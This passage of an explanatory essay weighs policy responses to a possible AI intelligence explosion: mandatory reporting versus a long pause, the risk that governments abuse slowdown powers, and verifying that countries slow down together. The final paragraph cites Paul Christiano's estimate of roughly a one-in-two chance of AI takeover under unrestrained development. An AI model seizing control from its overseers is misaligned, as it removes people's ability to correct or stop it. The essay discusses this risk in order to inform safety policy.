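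The paper acknowledges much of this uncertainty, including that growth in computing power probably inflates its estimates and that its calculation ignores any shortage of compute or data. It argues that the stakes justify preparing anyway. This argument is convincing for reporting, because better estimates need data that only the companies have. It is much less convincing for a long pause, which would have drawbacks whether or not an explosion happened.

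Governments could also abuse powers to slow AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Publishing the thresholds and applying them to every developer would make that harder. A company or country that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Countries are more likely to agree to slow down if they can check that the others are doing so, and those checks take time to develop.

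Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers should probably slow down now rather than just prepare to slow down later. The slowdown he proposes in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) would last until developers and governments have the security and institutions to stop when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in two if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Someone who thinks that figure is far too high could still accept part of his argument. If a reliable way to pause takes two years to develop and an explosion might begin in one, that work has to speed up or AI research has to slow down.
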